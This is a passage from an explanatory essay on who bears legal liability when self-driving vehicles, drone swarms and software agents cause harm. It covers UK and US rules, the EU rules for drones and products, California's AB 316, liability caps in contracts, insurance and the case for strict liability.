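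The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, can't normally be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is engaged. If the vehicle swerves across a solid white line, the company answers to the regulator. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness, and must take over when the vehicle signals for it with enough warning. The Act provides for licensed operators to oversee vehicles with nobody in charge on board, which is closer to how a swarm works. The government has said it intends to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

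Compensation comes under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was liable, such as the manufacturer. As passed, the 2018 Act contains an exception that resembles a rule about release. The insurer must still compensate a bystander, but it doesn't have to compensate the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the vehicle begin driving itself "when it was not appropriate to do so".

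Neither Act covers drones. If the same approach applied to the delivery swarm, an insurer would pay the cyclist at once, and the courier and the maker would settle afterwards who was liable for the flight in that wind. The protection from prosecution would be harder to extend to drone operators. It makes sense for a driver who has handed over control within approved conditions, but an operator who launches in a forbidden wind is outside those conditions.

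### One person and many aircraft

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) current rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, make the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and require them to assess the weather beforehand. A pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, most flights beyond the pilot's sight also need an individual waiver.

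The proposed Part 108 would move much of this responsibility to the organisation. The operator would need a permit or certificate and would have to name an operations supervisor to answer for the whole operation, while other staff oversee flights. The manufacturer would have to declare that the aircraft meets accepted standards. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, drones would stay below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and take off from access-controlled places with approved boundaries.

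The proposal would also change who is at fault in some collisions. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to the drones (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A pilot who didn't give way when required would have a weaker claim against the drone company. Congress's auditors have found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft would avoid each other.

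The final rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. Until it takes effect, a company that wants one person to supervise 60 drones needs waivers and exemptions, whose conditions set out each party's duties.

In the EU, a swarm normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The registered drone operator, usually a company, must establish procedures and assign a competent remote pilot to each flight. Before take-off, the pilot must check that the surroundings fit the authorised limits. Since both have duties, a regulator can pursue the company for setting an impossible schedule and the pilot for ignoring wind conditions.

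Aviation rules like these generally don't determine who compensates the cyclist. Breaking one can be strong evidence of negligence, but a company that followed every rule may still have been negligent.

### Software agents and the contracts behind them

A company may be held liable for harm its software agents cause, even if it says the agents acted by themselves. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

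California adopted the same rule in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the state added through AB 316. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The ban has been in effect since 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts describes it as narrow but targeted.

The bill is narrow because it doesn't make anyone liable. The claimant still needs another legal ground, such as the state's general negligence rule. Under that rule, as summarised in the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill, everyone is liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness contributed. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault.

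It will be hard to tell the forbidden defence from the permitted ones. A defendant can no longer argue that the agents decided to do it, but may still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen that they would. Courts could read the law narrowly, as barring little more than a form of words. They could also hold that someone who gives a group of agents access to payments can foresee unauthorised payments in general, even without predicting a particular one. The second reading would give companies a much stronger reason to check permissions before release.

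Between companies, the contract often matters more than any of these laws. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees paid in the previous year. Suppose a retailer pays £60,000 a year for a group of agents that deletes order records and causes a loss of £900,000. Under such a limit, the retailer bears at least £840,000 of the loss, even if the supplier was negligent. The EU product directive wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. It stops manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, but they can still limit what they owe a business customer for a loss like this.

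The parties could instead agree that the supplier pays for losses when the customer stayed within the stated release conditions, and that the customer pays for the rest. This gives the customer a reason to check the conditions and keep good logs. But it also gives the supplier a reason to state the conditions so narrowly that hardly anyone can comply. A drone maker could set a wind limit of 2 metres per second and almost never pay. The customer should therefore ask for the test results behind each limit and refuse any limit it couldn't meet on an ordinary working day.

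### Who has a reason to test, warn, refuse and insure

| Approach | Test | Warn | Refuse a bad release | Insure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Maker and deploying organisation | Maker | Deploying organisation | Anyone who may have to pay |
| EU product directive | Maker | Maker, though a warning may not be enough | Maker, by building in a lockout | Maker |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Provider | Provider, through the instructions | Deployer | No requirement |
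| British self-driving rules | Authorised company | Authorised company | Mainly the authorised company, through the design | Compulsory for the vehicle |
| Proposed Part 108 | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, through the operating limits | Operating organisation | Not the rule's main concern |

The product directive gives makers strong reasons to test, but it does little to influence the courier's decision on a windy morning. Negligence law can apply to that decision if the victim can prove what happened. California's AB 316 isn't in the table because it removes a defense without adding a duty.

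Insurance can connect the two companies' incentives. In the wind example, the average injury cost is £500 per launch without a test drone and £50 with one. An insurer that can read the launch logs can charge couriers that use a test drone much less, while an insurer that charges every courier the same makes the careful ones pay for the others. EU law requires third-party insurance for drones above 20 kilograms, and most member states require it for some lighter ones too. Part 107 does not require it.

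### For and against strict liability

Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm even if it was not at fault. The European Union's directive calls this "the sole means of adequately addressing the problem of fair apportionment of risk" in modern production. That is a statement of policy, not a research finding, but good arguments support it. The cyclist gained nothing from the delivery and couldn't protect herself, while the companies profit from the swarm, hold the evidence and can spread the cost through prices and insurance.

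Strict liability also affects how often companies release swarms, a point the economist Steven Shavell made in 1980. Suppose that after paying for the test drone, the courier gains £40 per launch compared with using vans, but each launch still causes an average of £50 in injury costs. Under negligence law, a courier that takes proper care owes nothing for those injuries, so it launches even though each launch does more harm than good. Under strict liability, it has to pay the £50, so it uses vans instead.

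The same arithmetic supports the main argument against strict liability. A fire service may save lives with a swarm without earning any money from it. If it has to pay for every injury but receives nothing for the rescues, it may refuse releases that would do far more good than harm. Strict liability could also drive out small makers, who find it harder to buy insurance for a product with no accident record. Unless insurance is compulsory, strict liability also does little to influence a company that would go bankrupt before paying.

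Another weakness of making only the maker strictly liable is that the maker doesn't choose when and where to release the swarm. If the courier expects the maker to pay, it has less reason to measure the wind. The maker can add a software lockout, but a lockout can't detect a crowd that its sensors miss, and it may block an urgent flight that a person would rightly allow.

Strict liability for the deploying organisation, backed by compulsory insurance and a right to recover from the maker if the product was defective, is probably the better arrangement for injuries to bystanders. The victim then needs to identify only whoever released the swarm, and that organisation has a reason both to refuse bad launches and to demand good test results from its supplier. Germany similarly makes the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, liable without fault for injuries to people on the ground, up to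 a fixed limit. The case for strict liability is much weaker for losses between businesses that negotiated a contract, because they could have agreed beforehand who would bear the risk. Public rescue services may need public money to cover their premiums, so that the cost of insurance doesn't prevent launches that would help people.
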